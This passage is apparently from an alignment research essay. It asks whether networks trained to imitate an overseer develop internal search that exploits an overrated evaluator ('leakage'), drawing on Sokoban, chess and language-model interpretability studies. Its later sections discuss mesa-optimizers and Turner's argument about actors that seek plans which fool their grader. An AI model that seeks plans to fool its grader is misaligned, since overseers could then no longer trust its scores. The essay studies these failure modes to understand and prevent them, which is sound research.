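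Their most reliable design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has three layers of memory cells laid out like the squares of the board. Before every move it runs through all three layers three times, and carries its memory over to the next move. Nothing in the design simulates moves or compares plans, so any planner inside it has to come from training.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels. A network with a built-in simulator solved 84 per cent, and one whose layers copy the steps of a classical planning algorithm solved 56 per cent. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent. The DRC also solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when it was given up to ten idle steps at the start, but idle steps did not help a recurrent network without the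 grid-shaped memory.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by such behaviour. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned from examples to copy a planner almost perfectly. For leakage, however, the internal mechanism matters, because a network that plays well from a large stock of rules has no candidate scores for a search to exploit. An ordinary deep convolutional network with no memory between moves solved 96 per cent of the same levels, so a high success rate is weak evidence that a network searches internally. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC networks to imitate an expert player, which is much closer to the case discussed here, but they reported only how accurately those networks predicted the expert's moves.

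### Reading and rewriting its plans

Bush and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the DRC represents plans. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted from which side the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received the activity for only one square and had 160 parameters, too few to work out a plan by itself. The probes still did far better than similar ones given the raw board. Combined across the board, the predictions from the DRC's activity formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

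A network may carry information that it never uses, so the researchers also tested whether editing the plans changed the DRC's behaviour. They made 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The DRC normally chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The player took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. When they added random patterns of similar size instead, these figures were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent, respectively.

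In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on hard standard levels. They trained their own DRC for two billion steps, again by reinforcement learning. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the predicted direction of a box, the box moved in the new direction 49 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, since some pushes would have led straight to a dead end.

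Edits to the player's own predicted path had much less effect, at 7 and 21 per cent by the same two measures. The player's path seems to follow from the plan for the boxes. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

### How a plan grows, and how a rival removes it

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same network's weights and found that the plan could be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store routes. One channel, for example, is strongly active on every square from which the player will push a box down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when they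 did the same to the other 37.

Some weights start a plan by responding to the picture of the board and activating the squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend this activity one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two paths meet. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when something blocks it.

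Walls produce negative values, and the same weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it. This erases the last few squares and lets another route grow. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target went straight past a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value travelled back to the junction, and a route that turned there replaced the first and reached the box. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where a plan had just collapsed next to a negative square. It prevented the collapse in 85 per cent of cases for the channels that store distant moves and in 49 per cent for those that store imminent ones.

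Finally, in the channels for imminent moves, activity for one direction on a square suppresses activity for the others, so only the strongest soon remains. In a level with two equally good routes, activity for both was present at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had completely suppressed the other. With the suppressing weights removed, both stayed active. This winner-takes-all pattern emerged within the first 1 per cent of training, and it also developed in most of four other DRCs trained from different random starting points.

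So the network has a selector, and a proposer that generates pieces of routes and not whole candidates.

### What extra thinking time buys

Bush and colleagues gave the DRC they studied five idle steps before its first move, which added 15 passes through its layers. Over those passes, its plan became steadily better at predicting its later actions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and that the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels the network could solve only with idle steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, often blocking the way for another box.

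The network also sometimes took extra time by walking in a circle at the start of a level, without touching any box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began. On a scale where 100 means that the probe predicted every later box movement correctly with no false alarms, the plans scored 51, against 68 at comparable moments without a circle. They then improved faster than usual while the network walked. Forcing the network to stay idle for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

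The researchers also trained versions with smaller penalties for standing still. As the penalty fell, the networks stood still more and walked in fewer circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. Training had therefore favored more computation before an irreversible move, despite the penalty.

Extra time did not always help the DRC. It solved one level with 0 to 16 idle steps but failed it with 32 or more. The extra time it needed on a level also had little to do with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve that level, so the DRC's difficulties differ from those of an ordinary search program.

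### The mistakes it makes

Leakage is a kind of mistake, so it would appear among the network's failures. Most of these come from the proposer. In a maze of long zigzag alleys, the DRC solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however long it waited. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that it failed because the activity representing a route fades as the route lengthens, and the network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10. When they multiplied the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2, it solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. On a board of 40 by 40, a factor of 1.4 sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack.

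Other failures look like trouble choosing between plans. When two paths were equally good, the player took three steps right, walked back and went left. In another level it tried endlessly to put two boxes on the same target. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changed which plan it chose, in ways unrelated to which was best, and the researchers could not explain why. A faulty evaluator could cause this last kind of mistake, but nobody has traced it to one.

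### Whether the Sokoban network has an evaluator

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues reach different conclusions about the same network. In 2024 they defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They had looked for a number that measured how good each plan was and found none. Probes could decode the value of the whole position almost perfectly, but they probably did so by counting the squares the player was still going to cross.

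A 2025 proposal is that the strength of a route's activity acts as its score. Targets strengthen this activity and obstacles weaken it, the weights carry both effects along the route, and the network selects the route with the strongest activity. If this is correct, the 2024 search for a separate score could not have succeeded, because the same activations both store a route and determine its rank.

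The training reward subtracted points for every step, so a shorter route was worth more, but this score, the strength of a route, does not reflect its length. The network still usually takes the shorter route because routes grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first.

To separate the two, the researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and set the network's memory so that each route was already complete except for its last two squares. Both routes reached the target, the long one arrived with stronger activity, and the network chose it. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one.

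This experiment comes closest to showing an internal evaluator's error in a network's behaviour. Six extra pushes lowered the score by about 0.6 points, a small loss beside the 10 points for finishing a level, but the choice was wrong by the training reward and right by the selection criterion. However, the researchers, not the network's own search, supplied the overrated candidate. They inserted it half finished, in a state that ordinary play would hardly ever produce. The fault doesn't show in ordinary play because the proposer completes short routes first.

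Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, and the first proven case of one that acts in pursuit of a goal. There is good evidence that the network searches. It is less clear that the strength of a route is an explicitly represented objective, which the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires. Part of what the network achieves, its preference for short routes, comes from the order of its search and is not represented in any score.

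### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search written by programmers. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies this output with the outside search switched off. The network learned by supervised training on the results of searches run by an earlier version of the program, so it is an imitator whose overseer is a search program.

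They wanted positions that the network, Leela, could not solve by rules of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In a typical puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting each side's turn as a move. If Leela looks ahead, it should internally represent the rook's move before it has chosen the knight's.

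Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They changed a detail of the position that mattered to the solution but made little difference to the weaker network. Then they copied the activity for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. For most squares, this had little effect. For the square where the third move would land, copying the activity in one of the later layers typically cut the probability of the correct first move, for example from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

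They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. Switching off this link, one number among roughly 1.5 million of its kind, cut the correct move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

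This is good evidence that the network represents where a line of play will lead and uses that to choose a move. It is not yet evidence of a planning module, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025) extended the work on the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far and in what way depends strongly on the position, and that it considers several sequences of moves. This suggests that the network contains a proposer, but it is still unknown what, if anything, scores the sequences.

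Leela contains one obvious evaluator, a second output that predicts the result of the game, but the policy output does not have to agree with it.

### When later layers overrule the look-ahead

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which moves Leela would play if its later layers contributed nothing. Playing strength generally rose from layer to layer, but in many puzzles a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

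The look-ahead worked in the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move mattered as before, the link back to the first move was still active, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. In 63 per cent of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

Most of the winning moves led to a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its later layers generally favored safety. When the researchers altered activity near the end of the network to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72 per cent of the puzzles in which it had dropped the winning move. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

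The network could have been faithfully imitating a cautious overseer. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took the overseer, which is the search that generates Leela's training answers, and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. The search devoted on average 93 per cent of its effort to the winning move, so the network had departed from its overseer. They think such positions hardly ever occurred in training, so the network had not learned to make exceptions to a preference for safety that serves it well in ordinary games. Leela's prediction of the result also favoured the winning move over the network's choice in 97 per cent of these puzzles. A network can therefore contain an accurate evaluator that does not determine its choice.

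In planning-module terms, the late layers act as a readout that discards a good candidate. This is the reverse of leakage, but it shows that a readout can override the result of an internal look-ahead. Such a readout might also have saved the queen in the chess teacher's example, since grabbing a pawn next to a trap looks risky, but it would have done so without detecting the evaluator's error. Because it responds to apparent danger, it also rejects sound sacrifices, and it would probably accept a quiet move that the evaluator had overrated.

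### Language models

Language models are closer to the imitators that worry people, because they are trained mostly to predict what human writers wrote next. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found a form of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained this way and then trained further as an assistant. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

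The model therefore holds more than one candidate ending and builds the line to fit the one that wins. It is less clear whether an evaluator is involved. "Rabbit" may have won because something scored it as the better ending, or only because carrots and rabbits often appear together in text. In the second case, there is no estimate of how good each ending is for a search to exploit.

Small networks trained on artificial problems show more clearly when imitation leads to search. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to write out the path from the root of a tree to a given endpoint. It learned to start at the endpoint and climb toward the root, one link per layer. This is a real path-finding algorithm, but it needs no evaluator to choose between links, because each point in a tree has only one link leading toward the root.

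Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, studied a case that does involve a choice. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the network has to write down the one that ends at a named goal. During ordinary training, the network predicts each point while seeing the correct points before it, so after the first point it only has to follow the one link that leads onward. Networks learned this shortcut but never learned to look ahead to choose the first point, and on new problems they picked the first branch no better than chance. Some networks learned the task when they had to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier points.

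This weakens the old argument that anything able to predict a planner must plan. A perfect predictor would have to choose the right branch here, but training did not produce one. The overseer's answers revealed so much of each path that the loss barely rewarded search. An imitator trained on long written solutions may be in a similar position, with the difficult choices concentrated in a few words and the rest easy to predict from the preceding text.

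### Does training favour inner search?

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training would favour search because one general method has a shorter description than a separate rule for every situation. The Sokoban results fit this argument well. The DRC applies the same weights to every square, and with only 1.3 million parameters it plans on boards larger than any it trained on. A network that had memorized its levels should do much worse on new ones, but when Guez and colleagues trained a DRC on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with a single layer, run once per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

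But the design of the DRC made this method easy for training to find. Its memory is shaped like the board, its weights connect neighbouring squares, and it repeats the same computation many times. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory solved only 74 per cent of ordinary levels after the same training. The argument about short descriptions is little help in determining which descriptions are short for a particular design.

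One objection is that inner search wastes computation, because a module that generates and scores ten candidates discards nine of them. Training could instead improve the proposer until its first suggestion is nearly always good, freeing computation for other uses. The waste matters most when a network has to answer in a fixed number of steps. Leela's network has 15 layers, so any search has to generate, score and compare candidates within them.

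The evidence supports part of this objection. The DRC's circling shows that extra computation can be worthwhile, but the search uses that computation sparingly. It drops a route as soon as a wall blocks it and doesn't finish every candidate before comparing them. At most four directions compete on each square.

This is mildly reassuring about leakage, because a weak search is less likely to find rare errors. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 is severely overrated, choosing among four candidates would select an overrated one only about 0.4 per cent of the time. However, a long plan contains many small choices, so the network may in effect search over far more than four whole routes.

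It is also unclear whether "search" refers to anything definite inside a network. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them, and they conclude that the DRC does. Their evidence that it evaluates consequences is a set of examples in which the decoded plan first follows an obvious but blocked route and then changes. Taufeeque and colleagues, using a stricter definition, first doubted that the DRC searches at all but later called it a mesa-optimizer. The disagreement is mostly about whether the strength of a route counts as an evaluation, rather than about what the network does.

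Leakage requires an internal quantity that makes a candidate more likely to be chosen, that can misrepresent the candidate's worth, and that tends to rise with further search. The experiment with the long route showed that route strength in the DRC meets the first two conditions. It is an open question whether longer search in that network tends to find routes whose strength is misleading. The level that the network solved with 16 idle steps but failed with 32 would be a natural case to test.

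The table lists the parts researchers have identified in each network. No one has shown for any of these networks that its own search found a candidate its evaluator overrated and that the output followed that candidate.

| Network | How it learned | Proposer | Evaluator | Selector | Evaluator's error exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, playing Sokoban | Reinforcement learning | Yes, extends routes from boxes and targets | Partly: a route's strength acts as its score | Yes, the strongest direction suppresses the others | Only with routes that researchers inserted |
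| Leela's policy network, playing chess | Imitation of a search program | Probably: several lines of play | An output that predicts results, with no known role in choosing the move | Not identified | No; late layers sometimes discard a correct move |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing couplets | Prediction of human text, then further training | Yes, several rhyme words | Not identified | One word prevails; mechanism unclear | No |
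| Small transformer, finding paths in trees | Imitation of correct paths | Climbs from the endpoint | None needed | None needed | No |

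## How training on the overseer's answers corrects the module

The main reason to expect little leakage is that the imitator's loss depends on its final answer, which it gives after the planning module inside it has searched and selected. If the module picks an overrated candidate and the readout passes it on, the imitator gives the overseer's real answer a low probability, so the loss is high and training changes the weights to make the bad answer less likely. By contrast, the scorer in Bakshi and Bose's main robot experiments never learned from the planner's bad choices.

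But the training corrects the answer, and a network can improve an answer in several ways, some of which don't fix the evaluator's error.

### One training step on the trapped queen

Take the chess position described earlier, in which the teacher moves her rook but the evaluator scores a capture that loses the queen above both the rook move and a pawn advance. Suppose the selector picks candidate c with a probability k(c) proportional to

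g(c) exp(s(c)/τ),

where s(c) is the score, τ is 0.1, and g(c) is the weight with which the proposer puts the candidate forward, at first equal for all three. Let a(c) be the probability that the readout gives the teacher's move when the module has chosen c. The imitator then gives the teacher's move with probability

q = Σ k(c) a(c),

and its loss on this example is −log q.

Training works out how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect the loss, then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers it. For the score of candidate c, the move is proportional to

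k(c) (a(c) − q) / (τq).

Training therefore raises a candidate's score if choosing it leads to the teacher's move more often than the module's choices do on average, and lowers it otherwise. The formula does not include the candidate's true worth.

If the readout copies the module's choice, a(c) is 1 for the rook move and 0 for the others. The formula gives +9.3 for the rook move, −0.4 for the pawn advance and −8.8 for the capture. Assuming training can adjust each score separately, a step size of 0.01 changes the scores as follows.

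| | Rook | Pawn advance | Queen takes pawn | Chance of playing the rook move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 7% |
| After one step | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 31% |
| After two steps | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Much later | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 98% |
| True worth | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

After two steps, the rook move has the top score, though the capture is still overrated by 0.45. By the last stage, the gap between the two scores is 0.44, close to the true gap of 0.40, so the error that caused the bad choice is gone. Both moves are still overrated, and the rook move more than before. This kind of training cannot fix the general level of the scores, because adding the same amount to every score changes no choice. Further training would also keep widening the gap, well past what the moves are worth, because the teacher never takes the pawn and the evaluator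 is turning into a predictor of her choices.

In a real network, the scores share weights, so changing one changes others. The network might learn to recognize a trapped queen, which would help in many positions. It might instead lower its scores for all free pawns, or learn little beyond this one position.

The factor k(c) concentrates the correction on candidates that the selector favours, which are the ones whose overrating does harm. Bakshi and Bose had to collect new labels on their planner's own behaviour to achieve something similar. Because of the same factor, a candidate that the selector almost never picks during training gets almost no correction, however wrong its score is.

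### Corrections that leave the score wrong

The same step also changes the proposer. The logarithm of g(c) changes in proportion to k(c)(a(c) − q)/q, which is −0.88 for the capture and +0.93 for the rook move. Suppose training lowers the capture's weight to a thousandth of what it was. The selector then picks it less than 1 per cent of the time, even though its score is still 0.80. The pull on that score is proportional to k(c), so it drops from 8.8 to less than 0.1. Once the proposer has learned to avoid a bad candidate, training therefore does little more to correct the evaluator's mistaken score for it.

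A readout can also learn to use the evaluator's mistake as a signal. Suppose it learns that when the module passes it this capture, the teacher's answer is nearly always the rook move, and it gives the rook move 99 times in 100. If the scores have not changed, the imitator now agrees with the teacher 95 per cent of the time. The formula for the capture's score gives +0.4, so training now pushes the score up. Because the readout still passes the pawn advance on unchanged, choosing the capture now leads to the teacher's move more reliably than the module's average choice does.

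Of the three corrections, only a change in the evaluator removes the error in its ratings. Correcting the proposer leaves the candidate overrated, so the module can still pick it if anything generates it again. After the readout is corrected, the module may go on choosing the candidate, and the answers are right only while the readout recognizes the situation, which it may fail to do on unfamiliar inputs.

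Training usually changes all of these parts at once, and it is hard to predict which change will reduce the loss most. A broad rule in the readout can be quick to learn. Such a rule might resemble the general bias toward safe moves in the late layers of the chess network Leela, although nobody has shown that this bias arose to correct a faulty evaluator. Once changes to any one part have brought the loss down, further training changes the others little.

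### When the selector makes a hard choice

The calculation above relied on a selector that draws candidates at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the scores. If the selector instead always takes the candidate with the highest score, lowering the capture's score from 0.80 to 0.79 leaves it the top candidate, so the answer and the loss stay the same. The gradient on its score is exactly zero until the capture ties with another candidate.

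With a hard selector, the readout still receives a gradient because it operates after the choice. It is therefore the easiest part to correct, but correcting it leaves the evaluator's error in place.

A very sharp random selector can have nearly the same problem. At τ = 0.01, the module picks the rook move about once in 70 billion tries. If the readout gives the rook move 5 per cent of the time even when the module has chosen something else, the pull on the capture's score is about 0.00000003, compared with 8.8 before, because a small change in the score would hardly affect how often the rook move appears.

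One way around this is to learn by trial and error. The network makes its internal choices at random and produces an answer. Training then makes the choices that preceded a low loss more likely. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber et al., 2018) used this method for a network with a built-in tree search. The method is correct on average but very noisy, because many internal decisions contribute to a single answer and it is hard to tell which of them helped. The paper estimates that there are between about M log M and M² such decisions for M simulated lines of play.

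They reduced the noise by computing the answer the network would have given after each simulation. A simulation's choices then get credit for how much the loss fell from that point on, rather than for the whole final loss. This estimate is still correct on average. They also tried giving less weight to later improvements, which makes the estimate wrong on average but steadier, and the networks trained this way performed better. Sending a usable correction into the search therefore takes some care, even when designers know exactly where the search is. Nobody does this for a module that arose by itself during training, so training may favour modules whose choices are soft enough to learn from.

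### Training an evaluator through the search

Programmers have usually trained evaluators separately and then added them to a search. Guez and colleagues point out that this training doesn't account for how the search will combine the scores into a decision. They trace the alternative, tuning the evaluator so that the whole search gives good results, to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Gerald Tesauro's comparison training of 1988 does this with supervised learning on experts' preferences, much like the imitation described here. Methods that tune the evaluator for the whole search have succeeded in chess, checkers and shogi.

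Decision-focused learning applies the same idea outside games. It trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions made from its predictions, because the predictor that is most accurate on average may not lead to the best decisions.

For example, a delivery driver might choose each morning between a motorway, which always takes 40 minutes, and a back road, which takes 20 minutes in light traffic, 28 in medium and 90 in heavy. The three conditions are equally common. Her predictor can only fit a straight line to the three cases.

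| Traffic | Back road, true minutes | Line with the smallest squared error | Line chosen for its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 11 | 15 |
| Medium | 28 | 46 | 30 |
| Heavy | 90 | 81 | 45 |

If she uses the more accurate line, she takes the motorway in medium traffic, because 46 is more than 40, and her journey takes 12 minutes longer. Her journeys then average 33.3 minutes. With the other line, she makes the right choice every day and averages 29.3 minutes, although that line's typical error is 26 minutes instead of 13.

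That line estimates 45 minutes for the back road in heavy traffic, which is far too low. The mistake is harmless while the motorway takes 40 minutes, because she still chooses the motorway, so training on decisions doesn't correct it. If roadworks slowed the motorway to 60 minutes, she would take the back road and spend 90 minutes there.

Imitation training scores the predictor on whether the decision matches the overseer's, whereas outcome-based training scores it on how well the decision turns out. Both tend to remove the evaluator's errors that changed answers during training, but can leave other errors of any size.

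### A tree search that learned by imitation

MCTSnet is the closest thing to a direct test. Its designers deliberately gave this imitator a planning module and trained the whole network on an overseer's moves. The task was again Sokoban, with four boxes.

In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation starts at the current position and follows a tree of possible moves until it reaches a new position. It scores that position and passes the score back up the path, updating an average at each step. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often. MCTSnet keeps this pattern but replaces the hand-written rules with small networks. One network describes each new position with a list of 128 numbers instead of a single score. Others choose which moves to explore and combine the results, and a readout turns the combined result into move probabilities.

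The overseer was an ordinary tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. Guez and colleagues recorded its play on 250,000 levels, of which it solved about 92 per cent. MCTSnet then learned to predict its moves with only 25 simulations of its own. Both used the exact rules of the game, so they could misjudge the value of a position but not the result of a move.

| Search with 25 simulations per move | Levels solved |
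|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search with a pre-trained value function | about 30% |
| Ordinary tree search with pre-trained value and policy networks | about 65% |
| MCTSnet | 84% |

Ordinary search with a value function needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. Training an evaluator together with the rest of the system can therefore make it perform well in a small search where it previously performed poorly.

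It is unclear how much of the gain comes from training through the search. A list of 128 numbers can hold far more information than a running average, and Guez and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this richer memory. A cleaner comparison would train the same single-score evaluator both through the search and separately from it.

Some details suggest which parts of the network the training corrected. When the network chose which moves to explore at random instead of by a learned rule, it still performed reasonably, because the other parts had learned to make good use of whatever the search found. The part that carries information up the tree had a gate that could block it. Guez and colleagues observed that during training the network quickly reduced the influence of information from below, then slowly let more of it through. Versions without a gate did worse with 10 simulations and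 became unstable with more than 25.

Guez and colleagues counted solved levels and did not check whether MCTSnet's remaining mistakes tended towards anything its evaluator overrated, so their results do not measure leakage.

### An agent with a deliberately poor model

Correction in the readout is clearer in an experiment where training could not change the faulty part. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) gave a Sokoban agent a learned model that predicts the next image of the board and the next reward. They trained this model first, then froze it. Before each move, the agent uses the model to imagine one line of play for every possible first move, normally five steps long. An encoder network summarizes each imagined line as a whole, and a final network combines these summaries with its own direct reading of the board to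 choose the move.

The agent learned from rewards rather than from an overseer's answers, but in both cases training depends on the output produced after planning. The agent solved 85 per cent of levels, compared with under 60 per cent for an ordinary network without imagination and 70 per cent for a larger ordinary network.

Weber and colleagues then replaced the model with one that was too small to be accurate. Its errors accumulated as it imagined further moves, so that pieces vanished from the board or appeared twice. The agent trained with this model still performed just as well, and even slightly better. They attributed the improvement to chance but said the noise might have helped.

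For comparison, they built a version without the encoder. It added up the predicted rewards along each imagined line, added a learned estimate of the final position's value, and chose its first move according to the total. This is a planning module whose choice goes straight to the output. With the good model it did about as well as the ordinary network, and with the poor model its performance collapsed. (These results come from a single agent for each model, while most of the others are averages of several.)

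Because the model was frozen, its errors were the same at the end of training as at the start. The correction must have happened in the parts of the agent that take its predictions as input. Weber and colleagues infer that the full agent learned to use the beginning of each imagined sequence and ignore the end, where errors had accumulated.

The encoder could do this because it received the whole imagined line. A readout that receives only a chosen candidate and its score has much less information, since an overrated move scored 0.80 looks the same as a good move scored 0.80. Weber and colleagues also trained agents whose model predicted only images, not rewards. These agents learned more slowly, but after three billion steps their performance came close to the original agent's. So a network can benefit from looking ahead even when its model provides no explicit score.

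The poor model made frequent errors, so the encoder had many training examples for learning to discount them. A readout has few chances to learn when to ignore a model that is wrong in only one position in 10,000.

### Searching only where the model is accurate

The imagined lines also stayed close to the agent's normal play. After the first move of each line, a small network chose the remaining moves, and an extra loss term trained it to imitate the full agent's choices. Weber and colleagues also tried random moves and a pre-trained policy, and found imitation particularly efficient. One benefit they mention is that the imagined lines resemble the agent's real play. The model had learned from the play of a partly trained agent, so it probably predicted familiar lines best.

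MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, depends on this even more. It plans with a learned model that is trained only to predict rewards, the value of positions and the moves that the search will favour, so the model doesn't have to predict what the next position looks like.

The theory behind such models uses the idea of value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real game for a given set of policies (ways of playing) if it predicts the correct return for each of them, even if it is wrong about everything else. Suppose no policy in the set ever pushes a box into a corner. Treating corner pushes as harmless then doesn't stop a model from being value-equivalent for that set. But a search that could try any move would soon try a corner push, and the model would wrongly evaluate it as harmless.

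A learned policy constrains MuZero's search by directing most of its simulations towards moves that the program already tends to play. Training has tested the model mainly on those moves, so the policy steers the search away from errors that the model still contains. This also limits how much the search can improve on the policy by trying very different moves, because it has little reliable information about them.

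A planning module inside an imitator could be safe for the same reason. If its proposer mostly generates answers like the overseer's, the evaluator only has to rank plausible answers, and how it would score a strange one doesn't matter. Training on the overseer's answers pushes the proposer toward generating such answers, as the weights g(c) showed.

### Turner's case against maximizing a grader

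The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that exploitation of an evaluator is a problem with a particular design, not with planning in general. In the design he criticizes, an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is to get high scores. If the designers succeed completely, the actor will prefer any plan that fools the grader to an honest plan with a lower score, and it will find more such plans as it becomes more capable. The system therefore works against itself, with the actor trying to deceive a grader that has to avoid being deceived.

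*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, the third of Turner's essays on the subject, compares two imaginary children. The first has been brought up by his mother to care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second cares about working hard. The first child will behave well however clever he becomes only if the plan his mother would rate highest involves real work, so her judgement must be sound for every plan he might think of. The second child also judges his plans, and sometimes wrongly. But Turner argues that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against", so this child has no reason to look for plans that he would misjudge.

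An agent can use an evaluator without aiming for a high score from it. Turner sketches a program for such an agent, which wants to make diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first that raises the number of diamonds it expects. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. He adds that an agent able to predict the results of its own thinking would avoid any search method it expected to fool it, since being fooled leads to fewer diamonds.

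One of the sketch's critics objected that a loop which keeps making whatever changes raise a score is an ordinary search for high scores, and asked what would have to change for it to count as the bad design. Turner answered that the agent in his sketch wants diamonds and uses the score as a guide, whereas an agent with the bad design wants the score itself. The critic did not find this distinction precise enough to tell which design a real proposal used.

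The critic also argued that this only moves the problem to training, because somebody still has to give the second child his values. If his mother rewards the wrong things while raising him, he may come to value difficulty for its own sake and enrol in harder and harder courses as his grades get worse. To prevent this, she has to judge his behaviour well during training, which is close to what a reliable grader would have had to do. Turner and his supporters replied that the requirements differ in degree. Slightly wrong values may still lead to good behaviour, but a grader under strong search has to be right about the worst plan that anyone can find.

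Readers of Turner's essay raised further doubts. One thought his real objection was to simple graders that nobody updates and that must judge an enormous range of plans. Another expected a sufficiently reflective agent to work out what its scattered values were for, state them as an explicit goal and maximize it, which would bring the old problem back later.

Some of the dispute comes down to degree, and the selector from the chess example shows how. Choosing candidates with probabilities proportional to g(c) exp(s(c)/τ) is the way of choosing that maximizes

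average score − τ × (KL divergence from the proposer's distribution).

Lowering τ gives more weight to the evaluator's score and less to the proposer's tendencies. No particular value of τ separates a system that has an evaluator from one that optimizes for its score.

### Which description fits a trained module

If the designers had trained the proposer to find candidates that score well, each log weight would change in proportion to k(c) times the amount by which the candidate's score exceeds the average. In the trapped queen position, the changes would be +0.03 for the capture and −0.02 for the rook move, so the proposer would learn the evaluator's weaknesses and suggest the losing capture more often. Training on the overseer's answers changes the same weights by −0.88 and +0.93, which teaches the proposer to avoid weaknesses in the evaluator that have caused wrong answers.

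In this respect, a module inside an imitator is much closer to Turner's second child. Training keeps the score only as far as it helps the network reproduce the overseer's answers, and changes the score when it makes those answers harder to reproduce. Training does not reward any part of the network for a high score.

When the trained network runs, however, training no longer corrects anything, and the selector chooses by the score alone. Turner's agent could also notice that a certain kind of search was likely to fool it and stop searching that way. None of the planning found so far inside trained game-playing networks is known to include such a check, so this part of his defence does not carry over.

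How strongly the network optimizes the evaluator's score depends on how the proposer works. If the proposer generates a few candidates using patterns learned in training, as the imagination-augmented agents did after their first move, the network optimizes the score only weakly. If it searches by small steps that raise the score, it will move towards any nearby candidates that the evaluator overrates, even though training never rewarded it for finding them. Imitation training can still penalize the resulting wrong answers, but only on the questions in its data, and only if those answers occur often enough to affect the loss.

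## How much leakage a small imitation error still allows

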